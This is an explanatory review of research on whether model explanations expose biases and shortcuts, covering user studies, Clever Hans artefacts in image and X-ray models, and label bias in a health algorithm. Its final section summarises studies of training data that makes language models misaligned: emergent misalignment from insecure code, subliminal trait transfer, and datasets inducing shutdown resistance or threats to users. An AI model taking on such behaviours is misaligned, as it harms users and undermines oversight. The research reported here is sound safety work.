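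The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They saw ten photographs with the classifier's outputs, which were wrong for a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. They said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background rose from 12 to 25.

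These are large changes, but the study had no comparison group that answered twice without seeing explanations. Some students might have worked out the role of snow just by looking at the two mistakes again, since 12 had already suggested it. The shortcut was also easy to recognise once highlighted, because snow is obviously not part of a wolf.

In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues asked people to choose between two classifiers that sorted texts into Christianity and atheism. Both learned from online discussion posts, in which author names and message headers revealed the category. The researchers had removed many of these clues from one classifier's training data. That classifier scored lower than the other on posts from the same collection (88.6% versus 94.0%) but higher on web pages about religion (69.0% versus 57.3%).

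Online workers with no expertise in machine learning compared explanations of the two classifiers. They were good at picking the one that worked better on the web pages, even though the other would have scored higher on a standard accuracy test. However, *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) treats comparing two models as a different task from finding the fault in a single model. A hospital that buys a classifier usually has no cleaner version to compare it with.

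### Judging faulty dog classifiers

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Over 80% reported some experience with machine learning. Participants saw photographs of dogs with the model's breed labels and heatmaps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether the model was ready to sell.

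One model worked normally. Three others usually got the breed wrong, because one was trained on random labels, one had the learned weights in its last layer erased, and one was tested on breeds that weren't in its training data. Participants rejected these three mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong, and rarely because of the heatmaps.

A fifth model had learned a shortcut. Its training photographs showed each breed against its own background, such as beagles in a canyon and Chihuahuas against a blue sky. The test photographs had the same backgrounds, so the model's labels were probably right and participants could not have spotted the problem from them. With plain gradients, the average rating was 2.35 for this model and 3.88 for the normal one. With SmoothGrad, the ratings were 1.98 and 3.77. But with Integrated Gradients, participants rated the shortcut model slightly higher,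 at 3.05 compared with 2.81 for the normal one.

The paper emphasises that participants were unsure about the shortcut model and that some still recommended it. But two of the three methods seem to have raised doubts. Most participants reported that the heatmaps didn't highlight what they expected. However, the study had no group without heatmaps, and a dog pasted onto an unusual background may look suspicious even without one.

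The larger study of 200 people by Adebayo and colleagues in 2022 included such a group. The researchers also warned some randomly chosen participants that a model might rely on spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings on the same scale.

| What participants saw | Normal model, no warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
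| Labels only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, people who saw any of the explanations rated the shortcut model significantly lower than people who saw only labels. They still gave it a 3, the middle of the scale, so they had doubts but didn't reject it. Those who saw influential training images also gave the normal model a 3, so the images may have made them more cautious in general.

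Only people given both a warning and TCAV scores clearly rejected the shortcut model. A warning alone didn't help, and neither did a warning with heatmaps. TCAV scores a named concept, which may leave viewers less to interpret than a heatmap does.

Each heatmap also explains only a single output, so people have to guess the general rule. In an experiment in *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), online workers edited hotel reviews to make a classifier less confident about whether the reviews were fake. With a BERT classifier, popular explanations of individual outputs didn't help. Participants did much better with a list of word weights from a simple model trained to imitate BERT. The experiment wasn't about bias, but finding a shortcut also requires knowing what a model responds to across many cases.

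### Gender and women's colleges in loan decisions

Most people know that a lender shouldn't mark applicants down for being women, so they need no warning when an explanation lists gender. They may miss the same bias when the model uses a proxy for gender. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 350 people in the United States.

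The researchers started with real records of small loans and gave each borrower an invented gender, so that women repaid late more often than men. They also invented a university for each borrower, and some of the universities were women's colleges. One kind of model used gender and another used the university instead. Each participant saw ten applicants, five men and five women. The model predicted on-time repayment for three of the men and two of the women, so women's acceptance rate was two-thirds of men's. Under US anti-discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 counts as evidence of adverse impact.

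Participants saw the model's prediction for each applicant and then made their own. Some also saw a bar chart of how much each attribute counted for or against the applicant. Afterwards, everyone rated the system's fairness across genders from 1 to 5. The table shows how the results differed between people who saw the bar chart and people who didn't. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

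| Outcome | Model used gender | Model used university |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the model's fairness | −0.89* | +0.11 |
| People who gave unfairness as a reason for disagreeing with the model | +33 points* | −3 points |
| Women accepted by participants | −13 points* | −7 points* |
| Men accepted by participants | −4 points | 0 points |
| Women's acceptance rate divided by men's | −0.13* | −0.10* |

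The bar chart helped people notice the bias when it listed gender, but not when it listed the university. In both cases, the chart made their decisions less fair and closer to the model's, though still fairer than those the model made alone.

The explanations also raised accuracy by two to four percentage points. This gain doesn't count in the explanations' favour, because the researchers had built the gender gap into the repayment outcomes, so anyone who followed the biased model more closely would tend to score better.

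The participants' written reasons suggest why they followed the model. One agreed that a woman would repay late because the chart seemed to show "more negatives than positives". Without the bar for gender, the positives would have outweighed the negatives. Participants who saw applicants' universities but no chart relied on their own opinions of the colleges. When shown a chart, some went by the chart instead, and one explained that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college". These participants mistook what the model had learned for a fact about the world, as did the business researchers described in the section on simulations.

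Changes in trust or perceived fairness are poor evidence of better decisions. Goyal and colleagues describe an experiment by Schoeffer and colleagues in which explanations that highlighted protected attributes lowered people's ratings of fairness. People who gave lower ratings overrode the model more often, even when this made the outcome less fair. In another experiment that Goyal and colleagues cite, explanations led to less fair decisions even after participants lost access to the model and its explanations.

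### Rating hate-speech predictions for racial bias

In a more recent study, Wang and colleagues tested whether attributions could flag unfair predictions about hate speech. In a small experiment, six annotators judged individual predictions for 48 online comments that mentioned race. Half of the predictions came from BERT and half from Qwen3-4B.

The annotators first decided whether a comment was toxic. They then saw three explanations of the model's prediction and used each one to rate, from 1 to 5, how much the model seemed to rely on racial bias. The researchers compared these ratings with the unfairness they had measured by swapping one racial group for another in the comment.

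The correlation was 0.43 for a version of occlusion that showed only how much each word mattered, and 0.34 for a version that also showed whether the word pushed the prediction towards or away from "toxic". For attention weights, it was 0.40. Four of the six annotators said that explanations without direction helped them more because they were less cluttered.

The explanation method that annotators found easiest to interpret, a gradient-based one, was one of the least useful. They rated its interpretability 3.18 out of 5, but their bias ratings had a correlation of only 0.12 with the measured unfairness. The method had done fairly well in the automated test, with correlations of 0.49 for BERT and 0.32 for Qwen3-4B.

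With so few comments and annotators, the smaller differences between methods could be due to chance. The experiment also had no group without explanations, so we can't tell how well the annotators would have done with only the comments and predictions. Because the researchers asked about racial bias by name, the experiment doesn't show whether anyone would have noticed it unprompted.

### What people need to know already

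An explanation shows what a model relied on, and the viewer has to decide whether that was legitimate. Judging the snow was easy because it required only common knowledge, and participants could reject the worst dog classifiers because they recognised the breeds. In a hand X-ray, a layperson may not know whether a highlighted finger joint is a sign of the child's age or a distraction. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge in their 2020 study that people might rely less on labels in a field they don't know.

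In the loan experiment, some participants didn't know enough about colleges to spot the bias. They noticed that the model gave the university a surprising amount of weight but didn't connect this with gender. One participant had already heard that the model was biased and thought Bryn Mawr was a women's college, but didn't know how to identify discrimination from the chart. An auditor from another country might not have recognised the college's name.

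A chart that doesn't mention gender can also be misleading because it seems complete. As the section on mathematics showed, a protected attribute can get a score of zero while a proxy carries the same information. In the loan experiment, people who saw a chart with universities rated the model 0.69 points more predictable on a five-point scale than people who saw no chart. They didn't rate it as significantly fairer, and they were no better at recognising its bias.

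Participants who trusted AI more before the experiment were less likely to notice the bias that worked through universities, and their decisions tended to be less fair. Explicitly telling participants that the model was biased didn't persuade all of them. One wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

### Showing people the data as well as the model

An auditor who doesn't know which colleges are for women could learn this from the training data. Goyal and colleagues came close to testing a data explanation and a model explanation side by side. After the first ten applicants, they told all participants that the model favoured men. Some participants who saw universities also got a chart of how strongly each college was associated with women or men in the training data. All participants then judged ten more applicants.

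The table shows how the results changed between the two sets of applicants, for people whose model used the university. An asterisk again marks a statistically significant change.

| Outcome | Model explanation, no college chart | Model explanation and college chart | College chart, no model explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of the model's fairness | −0.43* | −0.66* | −0.42* |
| People who gave unfairness as a reason for disagreeing | +3 points | +22 points* | +16 points* |
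| Women accepted by participants | +7 points* | +10 points* | +8 points |
| Women's acceptance rate divided by men's | +0.10* | +0.16* | +0.06 |

The college chart seems to have helped people recognise why the model's predictions were unfair. Only the groups that saw it became significantly more likely to give unfairness as a reason for disagreeing. People who had both explanations also showed the largest improvement in their decisions, although the paper doesn't directly test whether they improved more than the other groups.

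Much of this improvement only offset the harm the model explanations had done earlier. People who had seen both explanations and learned of the bias did not make significantly fairer decisions than people who had seen only the model's predictions. The ratio of acceptance rates differed by 0.03.

The college chart also appeared between the two sets of applicants, not side by side with the other explanation, and some participants later struggled to remember which colleges admitted men. Every group that saw the chart also learned that the model was biased. The experiment therefore shows that a data explanation can help people understand a bias they have heard about, but it doesn't test whether they could discover the bias themselves by combining the two explanations.

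## Biases found by explaining models trained on real data

In most of the tests described so far, the researchers knew which fault to look for because they had put it there. Others have explained models trained on ordinary data and found shortcuts that nobody planted. They often call these *Clever Hans* effects, after a horse in Berlin that became famous in the early 1900s for apparently doing arithmetic. An investigation in 1907 found that Hans was responding to the questioner's body language. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of research on shortcuts, Hans couldn't answer without seeing the questioner's face. Researchers confirm a suspected shortcut in a model in much the same way, by removing the cue.

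### The horse and the copyright tag

The best-known case in machine learning also involves horses. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared a Fisher vector model, an older type of image classifier, with a deep neural network on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs. Both models recognised horses with high accuracy.

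To explain the outputs, they used *layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP). It starts with the model's output and divides it among the units in the layer below, in proportion to how much each one contributed. It repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. If a unit has a relevance of 6 and received contributions of 2 and 1 from two units below it, those units get 4 and 2. In general,

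R(i) = Σⱼ [ z(i, j) / Σₖ z(k, j) ] × R(j)

where z(i, j) is the contribution of unit i to unit j in the layer above, and R is relevance. The scores of all the pixels add up to the output.

The neural network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and its rider. For some pictures, the Fisher vector model's heatmaps instead highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a small copyright tag naming the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and it was distinctive of that class. People had used the collection for years without noticing the tags.

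Lapuschkin and colleagues then cut the tag out of the photographs, which greatly weakened the Fisher vector model's "horse" output but left the neural network's almost unchanged. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector model's output changed from "car" to "horse".

These two classifiers are real counterparts to the ruler model and the lesion model in the first section. Both learned from the same photographs, but only one relied on the association in them. The edited photographs are better evidence of this than the heatmaps, because some heatmap methods also highlight conspicuous objects that a model hardly uses. *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) later applied a different explanation method to horse pictures from the same collection and again found high relevance on the watermark. This supports the earlier finding, but less strongly than the edited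 Ferrari photograph does.

### Grouping the heatmaps of a whole dataset

The tag can't be the Fisher vector model's only cue, because four-fifths of the horse pictures don't have one. Finding the other cues by looking at heatmaps one at a time would take a long time, and a person might easily miss a rare one. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed *spectral relevance analysis* (SpRAy), the clustering method that Delzer and Bender later used to label artefacts. It has five steps:

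1. Calculate an LRP heatmap for every image of a class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size.
3. Build a network that links each heatmap to the ones most similar to it.
4. Estimate how many groups the network contains from the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes it. If there were four completely separate groups, the four smallest eigenvalues would be zero, so a large jump after the first few suggests well-separated groups.
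5. Show examples from each group to a person, who decides whether the model is using a legitimate cue.

Clustering the heatmaps sorts the photographs by which parts affected the output rather than by what they show, so a group suggests a strategy that the model uses repeatedly.

SpRAy sorted the heatmaps for the Fisher vector model's horse pictures into four groups. In one, the heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, and in another they highlighted hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding. The other two groups highlighted the tag, one in portrait pictures and one in landscape pictures. The groups show that the tag mattered across the class, not only in the one photograph that a single heatmap explains.

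SpRAy also revealed a shortcut in the neural network, which had seemed the sounder of the two models. The network accepts only square images, so the developers had padded the edges of images that weren't square. Around aeroplanes, the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to treat it as a sign of an aeroplane. Lapuschkin and colleagues had looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes without noticing this. When they changed how they padded the images, the network's output changed substantially. An audit of the original photographs would not have found the padding, because the developers added it when they prepared the images for this network.

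SpRAy still needed a person to compare the results for each class, which is impractical for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2019; journal version 2022) added a score that ranks the classes. For each way of grouping a class's heatmaps, the score compares the distance between groups with the spread within them, and it averages the results. A high score means the model seems to use clearly different strategies for different images of the same class, so a person should check that class first.

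They applied this to a network called VGG16 and found several suspicious groups:

- For "garbage truck", the heatmaps in one group highlighted the same watermark.
- For "carton", they highlighted two watermarks, one in Chinese characters and one in Latin letters. The second also appeared in other classes.
- For "stole", a kind of shawl, they highlighted the heads of mannequins.
- For "laptop", one group contained many copies of almost the same picture, with different patterns on the lid.

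Anders and colleagues also clustered the relevance of units inside the network, which can reveal cues that don't appear in a fixed place. For "swimming trunks", the two most distinct groups were good pictures of swimming trunks, so a distinct group may not indicate a bias and needs to be checked. The third showed men's bare upper bodies, which often appear with swimming trunks but shouldn't identify them.

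Natural shortcuts are hard to find by looking for unusual images, because they appear alongside real evidence. Anders and colleagues put a small grey patch on a quarter of the aeroplanes in a training set, and a standard method for detecting unusual activations did little better than chance at finding the affected images. The method found them perfectly when the patch was on pictures of other things relabelled as aeroplanes, because the patch was then the only evidence for the label.

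### Why a list of cases is not a rate

These examples show that shortcuts occur in widely used datasets and models, but not how common shortcuts are, because the number found depends on where people looked and what their methods could detect.

Anders and colleagues tested SpRAy on handwritten digits. They trained ten networks, each on data where 20% of the examples of one digit had a distinctive colour. They then coloured every test image to see whether each network had learned to associate the colour with that digit. SpRAy detected most of these shortcuts but missed some. The network for the digit 8 often mistook other coloured digits for an 8, but its heatmaps formed no clear groups.

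They also checked the ImageNet ranking by inspecting the 20 highest-scoring classes, the 20 lowest and 63 chosen at random. A high score was a strong sign that a class contained a suspicious pattern, but a low score didn't rule one out, even among the bottom 2% of classes.

Anders and colleagues found suspicious patterns only sporadically in the 63 random classes, which are the closest this work comes to a fair sample. However, this result covers one network and one dataset, and they used their own understanding of the pictures to decide what counted as suspicious. To estimate how common shortcuts are, researchers would need to draw models at random, search each one in the same way, confirm every candidate by changing the input, and know how many shortcuts the search misses. Published cases are far from a random sample, partly because a striking shortcut is more interesting to report than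 a search that found nothing.

### From the model back to the data

When an explanation suggests that a model relies on a shortcut, researchers can find the training images that contain the pattern and count how often it occurs with each label. They can also remove the pattern from some images or add it to others to see whether the model's output changes. They can then correct the data or the model and test again.

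*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) partly automates this process for medical models. One dataset they use is ISIC 2019, the skin photographs that Drenkow and colleagues audited before training a model. In these photographs, colourful band-aids tend to appear near benign lesions, and rulers and ink marks near malignant ones. A model that treats a band-aid as a sign of a benign lesion could miss a melanoma in a patient who is wearing a band-aid.

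They looked for shortcuts by applying SpRAy to the images, as Anders and colleagues did. They also clustered the network's internal units by how the network used them, and looked for outliers. In networks trained to detect melanoma, this revealed groups of units that responded to band-aids, rulers or a bluish tint.

Clustering the relevance of internal units separated the photographs with rulers into a group, but heatmaps of the input did not, probably because rulers appear in many positions. On chest X-rays that the researchers had artificially brightened, clustering heatmaps revealed the brightness clearly, while the map of internal units did not. Pahde and colleagues eventually detected every artefact they considered, but they knew about those artefacts in advance. They also warn that unusual behaviour may be medically valid and merely rare, so an expert has to judge it.

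To find all the affected images, they start with a few examples and use a concept method to find the artefact's direction h in the activations. If a(x) is the list of activations for image x, its bias score is

s = h · a(x)

A person checks the images with the highest scores, corrects the labels and recalculates the direction. For rulers in skin photographs and pacemakers in chest X-rays, the highest-scoring images without an artefact label did contain the artefact, so a count based on the original labels would have been too low.

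Counting how often an artefact appears in each class is informative even when the artefact is rare. Suppose that band-aids appear in 300 of 10,000 photographs of benign lesions and 3 of 2,000 photographs of malignant ones, which makes them 20 times as common among the benign lesions. Only 2.5% of the photographs contain one, so knowing whether there is a band-aid removes only 0.005 bits of uncertainty about the diagnosis, compared with 0.28 for the ruler in the first section. An audit that ranked attributes by utility would put band-aids near the bottom, but an explanation of the trained model could still reveal that a band-aid strongly affects the output for the few patients who have one.

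Whether to correct the model depends on what the pattern means. In the chest X-ray dataset, CheXpert, patients with an enlarged heart have pacemakers more often than healthy patients do. Unlike a band-aid, a pacemaker has some medical relevance, and the association might hold in other hospitals too. But pacemakers don't cause the heart to enlarge, and a model that relied on them could do worst for patients with untreated heart disease.

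Deleting every affected image is the simplest correction, but it discards anything else the model could learn from them. Anders and colleagues propose adding the artefact to images of other classes and training the model further, so that the artefact no longer distinguishes one class from another. They also propose removing the artefact's direction from the model's activations, which needs little or no training. Pahde and colleagues compare similar corrections and report that their approach mitigated the shortcuts in three types of network. Delzer and Bender also compared such methods and found mixed results.

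Removing a direction can also cause what Pahde and colleagues call "collateral damage". For example, a network may use overlapping activations for lesion colours and for natural differences in skin tone, so suppressing one could make the model worse at recognising the other. The final test should therefore include ordinary images as well as images where the artefact no longer predicts the label.

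### When many models inherit the same flaw

Developers often build an image classifier by taking a general-purpose model that has already learned to turn images into lists of numbers, called representations, and training a small classifier on those numbers. These general-purpose models usually learn without labels for any particular task, which researchers call *unsupervised learning*. If the representations depend on an artefact, every classifier built on them may too.

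Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, demonstrate this with chest X-rays. They recreated the situation early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when few scans of infected patients existed. They combined 2,597 older scans from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), all without COVID-19, with 535 scans from a newer collection on GitHub, of which 342 were positive. They passed the scans through PubMedCLIP, a general-purpose medical model, and trained a classifier on its representations.

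The classifier's accuracy was 88.6%, averaged over positive and negative scans. It was right about every NIH scan in the test set, but it wrongly labelled 40% of the 25 healthy GitHub scans as positive. The exact rate is uncertain because there were so few of these scans.

The overall figure is misleading because most of the classifier's success could have come from recognising the source of each scan. The test set had 70 positive scans, all from GitHub, and 70 negative ones, of which 45 were from NIH. A rule that ignored the lungs and labelled every GitHub scan positive would be right about all the positive scans and 64% of the negative ones, for an average of 82%.

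To find out what PubMedCLIP responded to, Kauffmann and colleagues used BiLRP, an extension of LRP that explains why a model represents two images as similar. If Φₖ(x) is the k-th number in the representation of image x, the similarity of x and x′ is

Σₖ Φₖ(x) × Φₖ(x′)

BiLRP divides the similarity between two images among pairs of regions, one from each image. For pairs of COVID-positive scans, much of the similarity came from written annotations on both. The model correctly represented the scans as similar, since both patients had COVID-19, but it did so because of the text.

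This plausibly explains the false alarms, because healthy scans from GitHub could have similar text. The two collections may also differ in other ways, such as the equipment used. Pahde and colleagues mention an earlier case where networks trained to detect pneumonia could identify the hospital system that made a scan. Pneumonia was also more common in some hospitals than in others, and these two facts together are a good reason to test for a shortcut.

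Kauffmann and colleagues more directly tested CLIP, the general-purpose model from which PubMedCLIP was developed. BiLRP showed that CLIP represented two pictures of garbage trucks as similar partly because both had a logo in the corner. Anders and colleagues had found a watermark in the same class. Kauffmann and colleagues trained a classifier on CLIP's representations to distinguish eight kinds of truck, then added the logo to every test image. They also examined 16 kinds of fish, where the models responded to the people in the pictures. For the fish test, they kept only images with people and rebalanced the classes. The table shows accuracy in percent.

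| Model | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo on every image | Fish, original | Fish, only images with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
| CLIP without text features | 85.2 | 85.0 | – | – |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| BarlowTwins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| Model trained with labels | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 |

The logo reduced CLIP's accuracy by 4.5 points but hardly affected the other models. Removing the parts of an early layer that responded most to text restored almost all of the lost accuracy. This confirms that CLIP's representations depended on text and that this dependence caused the errors. The fish results are harder to interpret, because pictures with people may be more difficult. The model trained with labels also lost 2 points on them, though BarlowTwins lost 7.5.

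Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these flaws more to the training methods than to the data. CLIP learns to match pictures with captions, and text in a picture often helps with that. SimCLR and BarlowTwins learn to recognise different crops of the same picture, and a person in the middle is often enough for that. This explanation is reasonable, but CLIP also learned from different data than the other two, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effects of training method and data.

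Kauffmann and colleagues argue for correcting the general-purpose model, because otherwise every developer who builds on it has to find and fix the same flaw. This is difficult because a feature that is a shortcut for one task may be essential for another. For example, text is irrelevant when identifying a type of truck but necessary when reading road signs. They also acknowledge that detecting people is useful for many tasks.

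Unsupervised models that detect faulty products can have a similar problem. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) found that every detector it studied relied on irrelevant features in at least some cases. Kauffmann and colleagues later examined a simple detector that compares a new photograph with photographs of faultless products and reports a defect if the difference is large. They explained its output in terms of coarse and fine detail as well as pixels, and found that the output partly depended on very fine detail in the background.

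This suggested that the detector would be sensitive to how the photographs were resized. When the researchers switched to a resizing method that smooths out fine detail, the share of defects the detector missed rose from 4% to 26% and its F1 score fell from 0.92 to 0.80, even though the image quality had improved. With a step that blurs each image before it reaches the detector, the F1 score was 0.94 with the old method and 0.93 with the new one. The original test images could not have revealed this failure, which the researchers had predicted from the explanation.

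### When the label is the problem

The models above responded to the wrong part of the input. A model that responds to sensible inputs can also be biased if its label doesn't measure what people think it does.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers et al., 2019) studied a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The industry estimated that tools of this kind covered about 200 million people a year. The algorithm's inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients for extra care if their scores were in the top 3%.

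The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients with their medical records. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients averaged 3.8. If equally sick patients had been equally likely to qualify, Black patients' share of the selected group would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The bias came from the training label, a patient's medical costs over the following year, which the developers used as a stand-in for how much care the patient would need. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest possible reasons, including difficulty in reaching a clinic, competing demands from work or childcare, and less trust between patients and doctors. An accurate prediction of cost therefore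 underestimated how sick Black patients were.

Race wasn't an input to the algorithm, so its interventional score would have been zero. Smart and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Beyond Model Interpretability*, argue that ranking the algorithm's inputs would probably have highlighted past costs without showing why costs were lower for equally sick Black patients. They call for "socio-structural" explanations, which describe how institutions and social conditions shaped the data.

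Several other checks from earlier sections would have missed the problem too. Comparing average outputs between groups would have suggested no disadvantage, since the average Black patient was at the 52nd percentile of risk and the average White patient at the 50th. The gap appeared only when comparing patients who were equally sick. Comparing predictions with the label would also have suggested no problem, because Black and White patients with the same score had similar later costs ($5,147 and $4,995 at the median score). The researchers found the bias because they had a separate measure of the patients' health, which the algorithm was supposed to predict.

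To confirm that the label was responsible, they trained three new models that differed only in what they predicted. None used race as an input. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores from each model.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in this group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
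| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The other differences were smaller, so someone who compared the models only on how well they found expensive or sick patients might have thought the choice of label was unimportant.

Singh and Natesan Ramamurthy (2019), in *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data*, found that models trained on a public, nationally representative survey inherited the same kind of bias, so the problem is not limited to one company's data.

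Researchers disagree on whether the choice of inputs can reduce the bias caused by a poor target. *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) quotes a guide in which Obermeyer and colleagues write that an algorithm with a biased target will be biased "regardless of the input variables you include". But *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) used data released by Obermeyer and colleagues to train a simple and a complex model to predict cost. The simple model, which used fewer inputs, found more of the patients with high needs, however many places the programme had. Extra inputs can help a model predict the part of cost unrelated to illness. Leaving them out reduces the damage from a bad label, but an auditor would still need a measure of health to know which ones to leave out.

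Doctors corrected only a little of the bias. They could consider lower-scoring patients for the programme, and 19.2% of the people who eventually enrolled were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%.

Obermeyer and colleagues took their results to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients across the country. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the inputs and training procedure but replaced the label with one that combined health and cost. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

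## Forecasting a language model's behaviour from its training data

One way to test how much a dataset reveals about a model is to read the data, predict how a model trained on it will behave, then train the model and compare its behaviour with the prediction. As the section on text audits described, reading the data correctly predicted Tulu-3's odd phrase and the effect of relabelling LMArena's ratings.

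A dataset's subject can also predict broader changes in behaviour. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) trained language models from scratch on varying amounts of text about AI systems. Adding documents about misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against its developers' or users' intentions, made the models misbehave more. Adding documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened both effects but didn't remove them. Anyone who knew what the added documents were about could have guessed the direction of each effect.

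### When the content doesn't reveal the effect

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad example makes it misbehave in unrelated areas. They *fine-tuned* language models (trained finished models further on a smaller dataset) on answers to programming requests that contained security flaws, and the models became misaligned well beyond programming. A careful reader of the training data could have seen that the code was insecure but would probably not have expected the effect to spread so far.

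The spread of misalignment also depended on why the code was insecure. According to the forum post *emergent misalignment and emergent alignment*, the users in the examples hadn't asked for the flaws, and the answers didn't mention them. When the researchers made another dataset in which users asked for insecure code for teaching purposes, the broad misalignment disappeared. One explanation is that the original examples taught the models to act like a malicious assistant, while the teaching requests gave an innocent reason for the insecure code. Counting security flaws alone would not reveal this difference between the datasets.

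*Subliminal learning*, which Alex Cloud and colleagues also described in 2025, is harder to detect by reading the training data. A "teacher" model with some trait, such as a preference for an animal, generates data that have no apparent connection to the trait. A "student" model trained on those data can still acquire the trait.

In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) tested subliminal learning on five models. They instructed each teacher model to favour a particular animal and asked it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They removed any output that mentioned the animal and trained a student model on 7,500 of the remaining sequences. They then measured the probability that the student would begin its answer with the teacher's animal, using 50 prompts such as "What is your favorite animal?" In some models this probability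 rose by several percentage points, although the training data contained only numbers.

Data can therefore pass a thorough safety audit and still misalign a model, as Qureshi notes in the introduction to a 2026 interview with Owain Evans, who worked on both discoveries.

### Why the effect depends on the model

Yanagisawa and colleagues note that researchers have shown subliminal learning to work reliably only when the teacher and student start from the same model. Suppose two developers train different models on the same list of numbers, and only one model shares the teacher's starting point. That model may acquire the teacher's favourite animal, but the other probably won't. A forecast based only on the list would be the same for both models, so it can't be right for both if they behave differently.

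Let f(D, M) be the behaviour that results from training model M on data D. If f(D, M₁) and f(D, M₂) differ, no function of D alone can equal both.

The table shows, in percentage points, how much the probability of the teacher's animal rose in each of the five models. The figures are averages over several animals and over the course of training. In the second experiment, the teacher wrote worked solutions to mathematics problems instead of number sequences.

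| Model | Number sequences | Mathematics solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −0.2 | +1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +3.4 | +1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +9.1 | +0.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | +0.8 | +0.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | +2.2 | +13.3 |

Qwen2.5-7B changed the most when trained on number sequences and the least when trained on mathematics solutions, so a result for one kind of data would have poorly predicted the result for the other. For some animals, the probability fell. However, each student learned from a teacher based on the same model as that student, so the five students had different training data. The table therefore can't separate the effect of the student from the effect of its data.

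The training procedure matters too. Yanagisawa and colleagues repeated the training with a penalty for moving away from the original model's outputs:

loss = error on the training examples + λ × divergence from the original model

λ stayed at 1 for the first third of training and then decreased steadily to zero. With the penalty, the animal's probability rose by an average of 0.2 points instead of 3.0 for number sequences, and by 0.9 instead of 3.3 for mathematics solutions. The students still learned mathematics almost as well, improving by 22.2 points on a standard test compared with 23.0 without the penalty. Both versions used the same data and starting models, so the procedure must have caused the difference. The probability also spiked and reversed during some training runs, so the outcome can depend on when the developer stops training.

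These results show that a description of the training data isn't always enough to predict a model's behaviour. Measuring how often the choice of model changes the outcome would require training several models on the same large set of datasets.

### Guessing the side effects of 6,575 datasets

Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), from the research organisation Transluce and the University of California, Berkeley, ran such a test in *Mass Producing Training Data With Surprising Side Effects*. They published 6,575 small datasets that change a model's behaviour in unexpected ways. The collection covers eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown, threatening the user and answering as if it were the nineteenth century. One dataset consists of ordinary questions and answers, but a model trained on it responds to criticism with repetitive apologies.

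Ye and colleagues selected the datasets for their effects on one small model, Qwen3-1.7B, then trained five other models on each one. For 72% of the datasets, the behaviour appeared in all five. They conclude that the effects are largely properties of the data, which makes it reasonable to try to predict them from the data alone.

They also asked three versions of GPT-5.6 to identify each dataset's behaviour. Of the datasets where these models succeeded, 84% affected all five of the other trained models, compared with 53% of those where all three failed. The effects that were hardest to predict from the data also depended more on which model was trained.

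The 72% may overstate how well specific effects carry over between models. The five models belong to only two families, Llama and Qwen. An effect also counted if the behaviour simply became more common than it was before fine-tuning, and Ye and colleagues later found that fine-tuning on ordinary data can produce such an increase for some behaviours. Some of the agreement between models may therefore reflect the general effects of fine-tuning.

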